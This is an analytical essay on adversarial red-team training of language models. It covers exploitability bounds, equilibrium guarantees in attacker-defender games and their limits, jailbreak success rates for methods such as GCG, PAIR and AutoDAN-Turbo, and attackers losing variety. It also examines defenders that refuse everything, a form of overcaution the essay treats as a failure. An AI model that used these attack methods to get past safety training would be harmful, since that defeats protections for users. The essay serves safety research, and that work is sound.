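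SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, too long for training an attacker, so Gray and colleagues trained one against a fast network that imitated SearchBot. The attacker scored at least 42% against that network. Human experts scored only 5.7% against SearchBot itself, and Gray and colleagues describe it as unexploitable by expert humans. But the same experts had found only a fifth of the known weakness in the imitation network, so their low score against SearchBot is only weak evidence of what a trained attacker could do.

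They argue that SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable than its imitation, which is plausible because the imitation plays worse. But the 42% is a lower bound only for the imitation, and a bound for SearchBot would have to come from games against SearchBot. Timbers and colleagues did this in Go. Their attacker planned against a fast approximation of each program but played its real games against the full version. Similarly, a developer who attacks a small copy of a language model, or the model without its filters, has to replay the attacks on the complete system.

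In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) tracked two attackers over the course of training. Both attackers sampled possible moves, estimated how well each move would do against sampled moves by the other players, and chose the best. The stronger attacker could use the defender's network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The weaker one relied on a network that imitated people and on evaluations from a separate training run, and it saw only a few samples of the defender's behaviour.

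The weaker attacker's score fell as training went on, so the programs had become harder to exploit for an opponent who knew little about them. The strongest attack stayed about as effective, and at the end the most successful attackers still won 48% of the time. A developer who watched only the weaker attacker would have seen steady progress, even though the measured worst case had barely changed.

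### What an upper bound requires

The estimates so far are lower bounds on exploitability. To stop training with confidence, a developer also needs an upper bound. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) provides both for language models playing matching pennies. In this game, each player secretly chooses one of two options. One player earns more if the choices match and the other earns more if they differ, so an opponent can exploit a predictable player.

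Foster tested six models on 216 prompts each, varying the prizes, the model's role, the names of the options and their order. To estimate exploitability, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to choose the opponent's better option and measured that option's earnings on the other. The split keeps chance patterns in the first half from inflating the estimate. Like any other attacker, this fitted opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability. Foster also calculated 95% confidence bounds for an ideal opponent that knows the model's exact probabilities on every prompt.

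Without a source of random numbers, the models were easy to exploit, and the fitted opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. The results when models could request random numbers were:

| Model | Replies per prompt | Fitted opponent's gain (95% interval) | Bounds on ideal opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0 to 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0 to 18.5% |
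| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) | 0 to 15.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40 | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) | 0 to 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 40 | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8% |

The fitted opponent did slightly worse than equilibrium against Claude Haiku 5.5, but the same replies are consistent with an ideal opponent gaining as much as 14.3%.

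A simple case illustrates where the upper bound comes from. Suppose the opponent earns \$200 if the choices differ and \$100 if they match. A model that chooses each option half the time holds the opponent to \$150. If the model chooses the first option with probability $p$, the opponent's better option earns

$$150 + 100\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

dollars. A model that picks the first option in 20 of 40 replies looks perfectly balanced. But a 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 34% to 66%, so an ideal opponent could earn up to about \$166, or 11% more than at equilibrium. If the evidence is only 5 out of 10 replies, the limit rises to about 21%.

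The calculation needs a complete list of the opponent's options, samples of the model's behaviour in every situation the opponent can exploit, and a known equilibrium payoff. Pooling situations to use fewer samples can hide a weakness. In one version of the game, without random numbers, Gemma 4 picked the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had reversed the order in half the prompts, so the pooled choices were evenly split, even though an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every one.

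Matching pennies has two options per player, and Foster could write down every prompt in the experiment. In the safety game, each possible prompt is one of the attacker's options. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Testing some of them doesn't limit the failure rate on the others, so the only valid upper bound for an untried prompt is 100% unless the developer can justify an assumption about how it relates to the tested ones.

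## What does an equilibrium of the safety game guarantee?

Tests cannot rule out harmful replies to untried prompts, but a theorem might. Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt an attacker could send. In a talk about the same work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) presents this result as a step towards "a provably safe model". The proof is short, so it is easy to see what a developer would have to check before relying on the result.

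### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified version of Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' training game. A reward model gives each reply a single score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Liu and colleagues assume that:

- an unsafe reply scores −1;
- a safe reply scores at least 0, and more if it is helpful;
- a plain refusal scores exactly 0, whatever the prompt.

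They then argue by contradiction.

1. Suppose the two players are at equilibrium, but the defender replies unsafely to some prompt $x_0$.
2. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, or it would gain by switching. The defender's average score at equilibrium is therefore −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker.
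4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the players were not at equilibrium after all.

The equilibrium attacker may never send $x_0$, but Step 2 requires only that it could. The theorem therefore also applies to prompts that never came up in training. The argument fails if the attacker cannot send $x_0$.

### Random replies and near-equilibria

The proof treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can get a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. *MAGIC* points out that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average, meaning that the defender's expected score on each prompt is at least 0.

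A defender can have an expected score of 0 and still do a lot of harm. Suppose that a helpful, safe reply to a question about mixing cleaning products scores 1 and a dangerous reply scores −1. A defender that gives each reply half the time averages 0 on this question. Suppose also that the attacker always requests a bomb design instead, where no reply can score above 0, and the defender always refuses, which scores 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the cleaning question, where the average is also 0, and the defender cannot improve its score on the only prompt it receives. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, yet the defender would give dangerous advice to half the people who asked about cleaning products.

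Real training stops short of an exact equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues do not derive a bound for that case. The following one extends their argument and does not come from a published source. Let an unsafe reply cost $C$, let a safe reply earn at most $R$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the defender's exploitability, measured in score. The game is worth at least 0 to the defender, because it can always refuse. Its expected score on any prompt is therefore at least $-\varepsilon$. If it replies unsafely to a prompt with probability $p$, its expected score there is at most $-pC + (1-p)R$. Putting the two together gives

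$$-\varepsilon \le -pC + (1-p)R, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{R+\varepsilon}{C+R}$$

This holds for every prompt, so it also limits the worst-case harm rate $H(D)$. A developer who knows only NashConv can use it in place of $\varepsilon$. If the developer knows only that neither player can gain more than some amount by switching strategies, $\varepsilon$ is at most twice that amount.

| Most a safe reply can earn ($R$) | Cost of an unsafe reply ($C$) | Limit on harm at $\varepsilon = 0$ | Limit on harm at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
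|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.99% | 1% |

If safe replies get no credit, the limit is $\varepsilon/C$, which shrinks to zero as training approaches equilibrium. If $R$ and $C$ are both 1, which Liu and colleagues' scoring allows, the limit is $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. This never falls below 50%, because the credit for helpful replies can offset harmful ones. The cleaning-product example reaches exactly 50%, so the same assumptions cannot give a tighter limit.

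A higher penalty for harm tightens the limit but makes a small $\varepsilon$ harder to achieve. At a penalty of 100, one extra percentage point of harm lowers the score by about one point, so an exploitability of 0.01 leaves room for only about 0.01 percentage points of extra harm. Measuring the finished defender by $H(D)$, with a separate limit on refusals, keeps helpfulness from offsetting harm, but the guarantee then depends again on the unknown game value $v^*$.

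### A defender that refuses everything

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) object in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that the theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness. In the theorem's game, a defender that always refuses can be at equilibrium. It scores 0 against every attacker, so no attacker can gain by changing strategy. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can score above 0, the defender cannot gain by changing strategy either. La Malfa and colleagues also consider attackers close to this kind, and prove that moving a fraction $\delta$ of an attacker's attempts to other prompts changes the defender's average score by at most $2\delta$.

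The other extreme is an "oracle", a defender that gives the best possible reply to every prompt. It handles malicious prompts safely and is as helpful as possible on the rest. An oracle is also at equilibrium with an attacker that sends only malicious prompts, and it too scores 0 against that attacker.

Both defenders have zero exploitability, so a developer who used only that number to decide when to stop training could not tell a perfect model from a useless one.

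The objection depends on there being a prompt where no response beats a refusal. Paulus and colleagues want their defender to answer harmful requests with safe, related information, which they call a deflection. If the reward model gave some credit for a good deflection on every harmful prompt, the game would be worth more than 0 to the defender, and a defender that always refused would be exploitable. But its exploitability would equal the value of the game, which could be very small if a good deflection earned little credit on even one prompt.

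*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends the objection to attacks spread over a sequence of requests, where refusing at every step is again an optimal defence. It proposes requiring zero failures and then maximising worst-case helpfulness on innocent requests. The definition of $v^*$ instead limits refusals and then minimises harm. Both describe the same trade-off, but requiring zero failures is risky when the model cannot reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones. In the three-attack example, the developer would have to accept more refusals, perhaps so many that the product was no longer worth releasing.

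### Do innocent prompts rule this out?

The natural reply to La Malfa and colleagues is that the real training game includes innocent prompts, and Jaques stresses that the defender loses when it refuses one. Let $a$ be the reward for a harmless reply and $b$ the reward for refusing or answering correctly. The defender's game rewards are then:

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
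|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | $a+b$ | $a-b$ | $-a-b$ |
| Innocent | $a-b$ | $a+b$ | $b-a$ |

With equal numbers of harmful and innocent prompts, a defender that always refuses averages $a$, while a perfect defender earns $a+b$ every time. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium of this game, as long as the defender can do better. The reply correctly describes what developers actually train.

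However, it changes the game the theorem covers. A refusal no longer scores 0 on every prompt, so step 3 of the proof does not hold as written. Also, if $b \geq a$, then a harmful answer to an innocent prompt scores no worse than a refusal.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues try to connect the theorem to their training rewards, which include extra terms for following a set format and, for the attacker, keeping the seed's original intent. They propose treating these terms as limits on the strategies each player may use. The attacker must be able to write innocent prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. The score stays zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies "verbatim". Since nobody can impose strict limits on a neural network, training uses penalties instead. They argue that heavy enough penalties bring the result close to the equilibrium of the restricted game.

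The word "verbatim" is too strong, because the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and the new limits forbid that defender. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt without refusing innocent ones, which comes close to assuming that the ideal result of training already exists. The guarantee also covers only attackers who stay within their own limits, which real users have no reason to do. The appendix does not discuss the penalty for moving away from the starting model or the additional training on ordinary requests, both of which also influence training.

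If a perfect defender exists, innocent prompts make the guarantee stronger. The game is then worth $a+b$ to the defender, the most any reply can earn, and an unsafe reply earns at least $2a$ less. By the same reasoning as before, a defender with exploitability $\varepsilon$ gives an unsafe reply to any prompt with probability at most $\varepsilon/2a$. Helpfulness can no longer offset harm, because the defender has to earn nearly the maximum on every prompt. But if the best achievable defender falls short of $a+b$ by $g$, the bound becomes $(g+\varepsilon)/2a$, and nobody knows $g$ for a real language model.

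Experiments suggest, but do not establish, that including innocent prompts in training helps a model keep answering them. In *MAGIC*, a Qwen model was trained only on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker, and its rate of answering innocent prompts that look harmful fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. With the full method, which adds both innocent prompts and an attacker, the rate was 96.8%. Some of that difference may come from the attacker.

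Liu and colleagues' full method lowered the same kind of rate from 98.4% to 93.6% on a Llama model. Without either private reasoning before each reply or additional training on ordinary requests, the rate fell to 52.8%, even though training still included innocent prompts and a penalty for refusing them. A developer therefore has to measure refusals directly rather than infer from the reward design that they will stay low.

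### Requiring the best reply to every prompt

A Nash equilibrium requires the defender to give the best available replies only to prompts that the attacker sends. On other prompts, its replies need only be good enough that the attacker gains nothing by switching to those prompts. This is why the defender in the cleaning-product example can be at equilibrium.

*MAGIC* uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must reply as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If the defender sometimes gave a reply that scored below the best one available, it could raise its average score by dropping that reply. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply it gives must therefore have the maximum score for that prompt. A refusal or some other safe fallback scores at least 0 and an unsafe reply scores less than that, so the defender never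 gives an unsafe reply.

This rules out the half-dangerous advice about cleaning products. It also rules out a defender that always refuses, if a safe, helpful reply to at least one prompt scores higher than a refusal.

The stronger concept also gives a tighter bound on harm at near-equilibria. Suppose the defender's expected score on every prompt is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score for that prompt. Each unsafe reply scores at least $C$ below the best reply, so the probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon/C$, however high helpful replies score. With $R = C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 1%, compared with 50.5% under the weaker concept.

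But the stronger conclusion depends on a much stronger assumption. *MAGIC* defines the defender as giving the best reply to every prompt, and safety on every prompt follows from that definition without involving the attacker. To confirm that a real model meets this condition, a developer would have to check every prompt, which the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

Training does not enforce the condition either. *MAGIC* describes an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium as generally intractable for language models and only approximates it through alternating training, so the defender learns from the prompts that the current attacker writes. If the attacker sends a certain prompt once in a million attempts, the defender could fail on it every time and lose almost nothing on average. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's half of NashConv would then be large, because the attacker could gain a great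 deal by sending that prompt every time, but measuring that gain would require finding the prompt first.

*MAGIC*'s own tests show that the trained model was still far from this ideal. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that develops its own strategies, succeeded on 75.0% of harmful test requests before training and 54.7% afterwards. A different judge scored these tests, so disagreement between judges could explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

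### When the game is not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues drop the zero-sum structure in their method, AdvGame. The attacker gains if the defender complies when the original request is harmful, or deflects when it is innocent. A judge rejects any attack that changes the meaning of the original request. AdvGame also penalizes both players for moving away from their starting models.

They show that this game has a single equilibrium, and they give a formula for the defender's part in it. The probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

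$$D^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; D_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $D_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the defender's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 0.1. The exponential is never zero, so any harmful reply that the starting model might give keeps some probability at equilibrium.

How much harmful behavior remains at equilibrium depends on the judge and the starting model. Paulus and colleagues infer rewards from how often a judge prefers one reply to another. If a prompt has one safe and one harmful reply, and the judge prefers the safe one 60% of the time, the formula divides the odds of the harmful reply by about 58. A starting model that gave the two replies equally often would then give the harmful one 1.7% of the time, but one that gave the harmful reply 99% of the time would still give it 63% of the time. If the judge preferred the safe reply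 90% of the time, the odds would fall by a factor of more than three billion, and the harmful reply would almost disappear. An equilibrium of AdvGame is therefore safe only where the judge has a clear preference, and an attacker will look for prompts where the preference is unclear.

NashConv also loses its meaning as a safety measure. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's half measures how much more harm a better attacker could cause, but in AdvGame it measures how much the attacker could gain under its own scoring, which leaves out some harm. Suppose a defender never fails on role-play or translation but fails on 40% of long conversations, and the judge rejects all long conversations because they drift from the original request. Leaving aside the penalties for moving away from the starting models, the attacker has nothing to gain from long conversations. The defender therefore never meets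 one and has nothing to gain by improving. NashConv is zero even though the worst-case harm rate is 40%.

Paulus and colleagues' tests show something similar. Their penalty keeps the attacker close to readable text, and they say they focus on readable attacks. They tested a Qwen model with PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, and with GCG, which uses the model's internals to search for strings that are often unreadable.

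| Qwen defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame cut the success rate of readable attacks to 10% or less, but about a quarter of GCG attacks, which use unreadable prompts, still worked. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a separate filter could catch these prompts. A developer who relied on such a filter would need to test it together with the model.

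AdvGame resisted readable attacks far better than Self-RedTeam, even though Self-RedTeam has the stronger theorem about its equilibrium. Developers therefore should not choose a training method by the strength of its equilibrium theorem. The result doesn't show that zero-sum training is worse, because the methods differ in several other ways. When Paulus and colleagues replaced AdvGame's training algorithm and paired comparisons with alternatives closer to Self-RedTeam's, attack success on one set of precomputed attacks rose from 4.7% to 14.9%, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8%.

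### Conditions for relying on the theorem

An equilibrium guarantees safe replies only if the judge is right. Every result here concerns the judge's score, so if the judge scores a harmful reply as safe, a defender at equilibrium may give that reply without penalty.

The attacker must also be able to send anything a real user could send. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a given request and sends it as a single message. Liu and colleagues tested their trained models with X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans conversations, using ten plans for each of 50 harmful requests and three turns per conversation. It succeeded on 62% to 80% of the requests, depending on model size. Those failures do not contradict the theorem, which applies only to a single-turn game.

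Finally, someone has to verify that training has converged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee convergence. They stopped after 200 training steps, and Paulus and colleagues stopped after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever came first. Neither group reports the exploitability of its final model.

Liu and colleagues report that nearly all of their defender's replies were harmless by the end of training, and they take this as a sign that it was approaching the safe region the theorem describes. At the theorem's equilibrium, the judge used in training would find no harmful replies, but it found that their largest model still replied harmfully to 37.2% of the single-message attacks in WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts.

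## Does a losing training attacker mean that training has converged?

Developers often treat a losing training attacker as a sign of convergence. *Learning to Attack and Defend* applies this rule in its training method, AdvGRPO. AdvGRPO keeps the defender checkpoint from when the attacker's reward levels off, on the grounds that neither side improves after that and more training could overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

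An attacker would also lose steadily at an equilibrium with a low game value, so the rule is not unreasonable. But the attacker's success can fall for other reasons, which leave the defender exploitable:

- The two sides may be going in circles, with the defender giving up one defence each time it learns another.
- The defender may have forgotten how to resist attacks that the attacker no longer tries.
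- The attacker may have settled on a few tactics, which the defender learns to block while staying open to the rest.
- The attacker's own training may have stalled or weakened it.

### Going in circles

Suppose the attacker and defender play rock-paper-scissors and take turns training. On its turn, each switches to the best response to the other's current move.

| Turn | Who trains | Defender plays | Attacker plays | Attacker's result |
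|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Rock | Paper | Wins |
| 1 | Defender | Scissors | Paper | Loses |
| 2 | Attacker | Scissors | Rock | Wins |
| 3 | Defender | Paper | Rock | Loses |
| 4 | Attacker | Paper | Scissors | Wins |
| 5 | Defender | Rock | Scissors | Loses |
| 6 | Attacker | Rock | Paper | Wins |

After six turns the players are back where they started. The defender's exploitability is the maximum the game allows in every row, because any single move loses every time to the right reply. But a developer who records the result after each defender turn sees the attacker lose every game, and would end training if the rule were to stop once the win rate is stable. Recording the result after the attacker's turns would expose the problem, but only because this attacker always finds its best response.

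Every move in rock-paper-scissors loses to another move, but a language model could learn to resist role-play and translation attacks at the same time. A limit on refusals can still force the model to weaken one defence to strengthen another, as in the three-attack example, and an attacker could then keep switching to whichever method the model resists least, indefinitely. Training against earlier attackers as well as the current one makes this less likely, because the defender is then penalised for dropping an old defence.

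The language-model experiment best suited to reveal cycles shows little sign of them. Ma and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different iterations of their Red Teaming Game. The untrained attacker succeeded against the untrained defender 40% of the time. The last attacker succeeded against that same defender 70% of the time, and the last defender cut the untrained attacker's success rate to almost nothing. This looks like steady progress on both sides. Ma and colleagues infer a cyclic structure because the spread of results widened and then narrowed during training, but that can happen without cycles.

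### New attackers against a hardened Go program

Research on Go provided clear early evidence that a program can beat its training opponents and still be easy to exploit. In 2022 KataGo, which had learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions so that the attackers won often enough to learn.

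Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They added a rule that blocked this trick and trained again. The next attacker exploited an unrelated weakness by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. If each side plays both colours equally often, the game value is a 50% win rate, so a 97% win rate means an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

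Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Self-play had not exposed KataGo's weakness, perhaps because an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to exploit it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether repeated rounds of attack and defence would make KataGo robust. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest attacker levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved program. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With 256 positions examined per move, it soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on. The final version also beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds.

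Attackers that had trained against the final version could beat it, even though training was finished by the rule that a losing attacker means convergence. Attackers could also beat an official KataGo network that had trained on examples of the ring attack.

| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | Trained from scratch | Over 97% | Under 14% |
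| KataGo after training on examples of the ring attack | The 2022 attacker, trained further | 92% | 8% |
| The same | Attacker that found a new tactic | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The ninth round's attacker | 90% | 26% |
| The same | Newly trained attacker | 81% | Under 5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the defenders used different amounts of search and more search generally helped them. For instance, the ninth round's attacker won only 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Nine rounds of training did make KataGo harder to beat at high search settings.

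The newly trained attacker started from an early version of the 2022 attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, and it never played the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It still developed its own version of the ring attack. The final defender continued to beat the old attackers, so forgetting does not explain its weakness to the new one. Tseng and colleagues attribute this retention to the defender's training data, which still included games from all the earlier rounds. The defender had learned to handle the particular rings it had encountered, but not rings in general. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to counter.

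The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they were trained to beat, so a developer using the stopping rule could have ended training at any of those rounds. But the ninth attacker beat all three defenders, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the final one. The three earlier attackers had done poorly because they got stuck during training.

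KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network when it searched 65,536 positions per move. Ring attacks also beat a Go program they built on a different type of neural network. These results cover programs from 2022 to 2024 and do not show how exploitable current ones are. Researchers have since had related problems with attackers for language models.

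### When losing stops an attacker from learning

Losing can itself keep an attacker from improving. Many recent systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the attacker writes several prompts for the same harmful request and learns from how each one did compared with the group's average. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes a version in which the attacker writes 16 prompts, and each prompt scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the attacker learns nothing.

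If every prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group includes at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is about 81% when $p$ is 10%, 15% when $p$ is 1%, and under 2% when $p$ is 0.1%. In Tava's runs, the effect helped the attacker. As its training success rose from about 4% to 40%, the share of groups it could learn from rose from 39% to 89%. When an attacker's success falls, that share falls too. Its success rate may then level off because it has almost nothing to learn from, even if a successful attack exists.

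AdvGRPO gives partial credit for replies that are only somewhat harmful or detailed, so the attacker can learn from near misses. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that the defender still dominates if both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. AdvGRPO therefore trains the attacker alone before training the two models together. Without this step, the finished defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts was 32% instead of 22%, averaged over three runs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the runs without this step had a standard deviation of 17 points. A larger attacker also seemed to help. A defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker failed on 21% of the same prompts, compared with 32% for one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, in a single run of each.

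### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, which La Malfa and colleagues argue weakens the attacker. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe reply more likely and the attacking prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, training makes the prompt more likely and the harmful reply less likely. They argue that these updates conflict in the shared parameters, and that the model learns to avoid prompts it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones.

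That description alone is not evidence of a problem, because an attacker with its own parameters should also abandon prompts that fail. Any extra damage must come from adjustments to one role changing the other role's behaviour. The following calculation isolates that effect. It builds on La Malfa and colleagues' argument but does not come from a published source.

Let $u$ be the adjustment to the parameters that most quickly improves the defender, and $w$ the one that most quickly improves the attacker. A shared model moves by $\eta(u+w)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Now test each updated role against a frozen copy of its old opponent. To a first approximation, the gains are

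$$\text{attacker: } \eta\,(|w|^2 + u\cdot w) \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } \eta\,(|u|^2 + u\cdot w)$$

The $u\cdot w$ terms disappear when the two roles have separate parameters. When they share parameters, sharing helps both roles if the adjustments $u$ and $w$ are compatible, but if they point in opposing directions, $u\cdot w$ is negative and both roles improve more slowly than they would as separate models.

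The training log does not show which of these is happening. When the updated attacker plays against the updated defender, the defender's score changes by its own gain minus the attacker's. The $u\cdot w$ terms cancel, leaving $\eta(|u|^2-|w|^2)$, the same as for separate models. An attacker and defender that share a model could therefore both be learning badly while their results against each other look normal.

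The sign of $u\cdot w$ has to be found by experiment. La Malfa and colleagues froze a base model and gave each role its own adapter, a set of added parameters 1% to 3% the size of the model. They compared the resulting attackers and defenders with Self-RedTeam's on 100 harmful requests.

| Attacker | Target | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | Untrained base model | 18% | 9% |
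| Separate adapter | Untrained base model | 35% | 24% |
| Shared parameters | Defender with separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Defender with shared parameters | 17% | 18% |

The last two rows are the cross-play results, in which each method's attacker faces the other method's defender. Both the attacker and the defender differ in these comparisons, so the gap between 6% and 17–18% could come from stronger attackers, weaker defenders or both. In the first two rows, the target stays the same, and the attackers with separate adapters succeeded about two to three times as often.

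The attackers differ in other ways too. Self-RedTeam retrained the whole model instead of a small adapter. At 3B, the separate attackers' prompts averaged 233 tokens, compared with 59 for the shared attackers, and La Malfa and colleagues consider length and varied wording key to the separate attackers' success. The experiment therefore does not prove that interference between the roles weakened the shared attackers. They were still weak, whatever the cause, so success against them is poor evidence that a defender is robust.

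Stronger attackers did not reliably produce better defenders. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the 3B defender's failure rate was 72.1% with separate adapters, compared with 88.5% with Self-RedTeam. At 7B and 14B, the defenders with separate adapters did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's.

### Attackers that lose variety

An attacker can also start using a narrower range of prompts as it learns. A follow-up from November 2026, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), measures this with diversity retention, which is the variety of the attacker's prompts divided by the variety of the untrained attacker's prompts. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and variety is the average distance between prompts written for the same request. A retention of 1 means no variety was lost, and 0.5 means half was lost.

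| Training set-up | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trains too | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender trains too, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

At iteration 12, training the defender appears to preserve variety. By iteration 24 most of that advantage is gone, so defender training seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Each set-up had only one run, and chance visibly affected the results. The first two set-ups were identical until the first defender update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. Three earlier runs with a training defender had retentions of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so 0.891 is unusually high. Retention in the frozen-defender run was still well below all four.

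The co-trained attacker's prompts most likely became less varied because its reward counted only success. Over iterations 2 to 12, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, so training kept favouring similar attacks. In the last four iterations, 83% to 88% of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words. Prompts also grew longer, which accounts for part of the measured decline in variety.

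These attackers succeeded more often as their attacks became less varied, possibly because each defender update was small, at about 12 optimisation steps. A defender that trained harder might have learned to block the dominant pattern, which would have lowered the attacker's success with little progress against other attacks. This may have happened in AdvGRPO, whose best defender failed on 4.7% of the HarmBench benchmark but on 24.0% of DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the attacker's narrow range may explain the gap.

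A developer would also train a fresh attacker for a final test against a frozen defender, so fresh attackers will probably narrow their range of prompts too. This is not always a fault, because a single prompt can be a best response to a fixed defender. The success rate of a mixture of prompts is the average of their individual success rates, so no mixture can beat its best prompt. Narrowing is a problem when the attacker settles on a good prompt before it finds the best one.

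Tava's figures suggest that this happened. At iteration 24, the attacker trained only against the frozen, untrained defender succeeded in 67% of its attacks on that defender. The co-trained attacker, which had trained mostly against later versions, succeeded in 84% of its attacks on the same defender. With one run of each, luck may explain some of the gap, but the first attacker was clearly not a best response to the only defender it had faced. Developers can reduce the risk by training several fresh attackers from different starting points and keeping the successful prompts from all stages of their training.

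Making the attacker's word choice more random does not seem to be enough. *Learning to Attack and Defend* describes an attacker that received a bonus for less predictable wording. Its embedding diversity rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.34, while its success fell from 84% to 73%. The prompts still used a few fictional and professional pretexts. A second technique, which stabilised randomness without a bonus, left both figures almost unchanged. A reward for trying a new strategy might work better, but AdvGRPO has not been tested with one.

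### Populations and unseen opponents

Ma and colleagues build a population of attackers rather than relying on one, using a version of PSRO, the learned form of double oracle. Each new attacker is rewarded for differing from the existing ones, and old opponents stay in the population, which guards against forgetting and cycling.

They compared this with training against a single opponent. A defender trained against one fixed attacker beat it comfortably, holding the average toxicity score to −9.65, where scores below zero count as safe. But the same defender was still easy to exploit, and the score rose to +7.43 when an attacker from the population replaced the fixed one.

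Population training can produce attackers that work on other models too. The attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded on 56% of third-turn attacks against OpenChat, a public 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 19% for an attacker trained against one fixed defender. AdvGRPO's strongest attacker, which trained against GPT-4.1, also succeeded on between 82% and 93% of requests against three models not used in its training.

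These tests show that the attackers learned something general, but a decision about release depends on the defender. To test it, a developer needs to freeze it and expose it to attackers from outside its training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports its finished defenders' results on fixed benchmarks, not against newly trained attackers. Ma and colleagues tested a defender from their population against an attacker from outside it, and the defender won. But that attacker had trained against a different model, so it had no chance to learn this defender's weaknesses.

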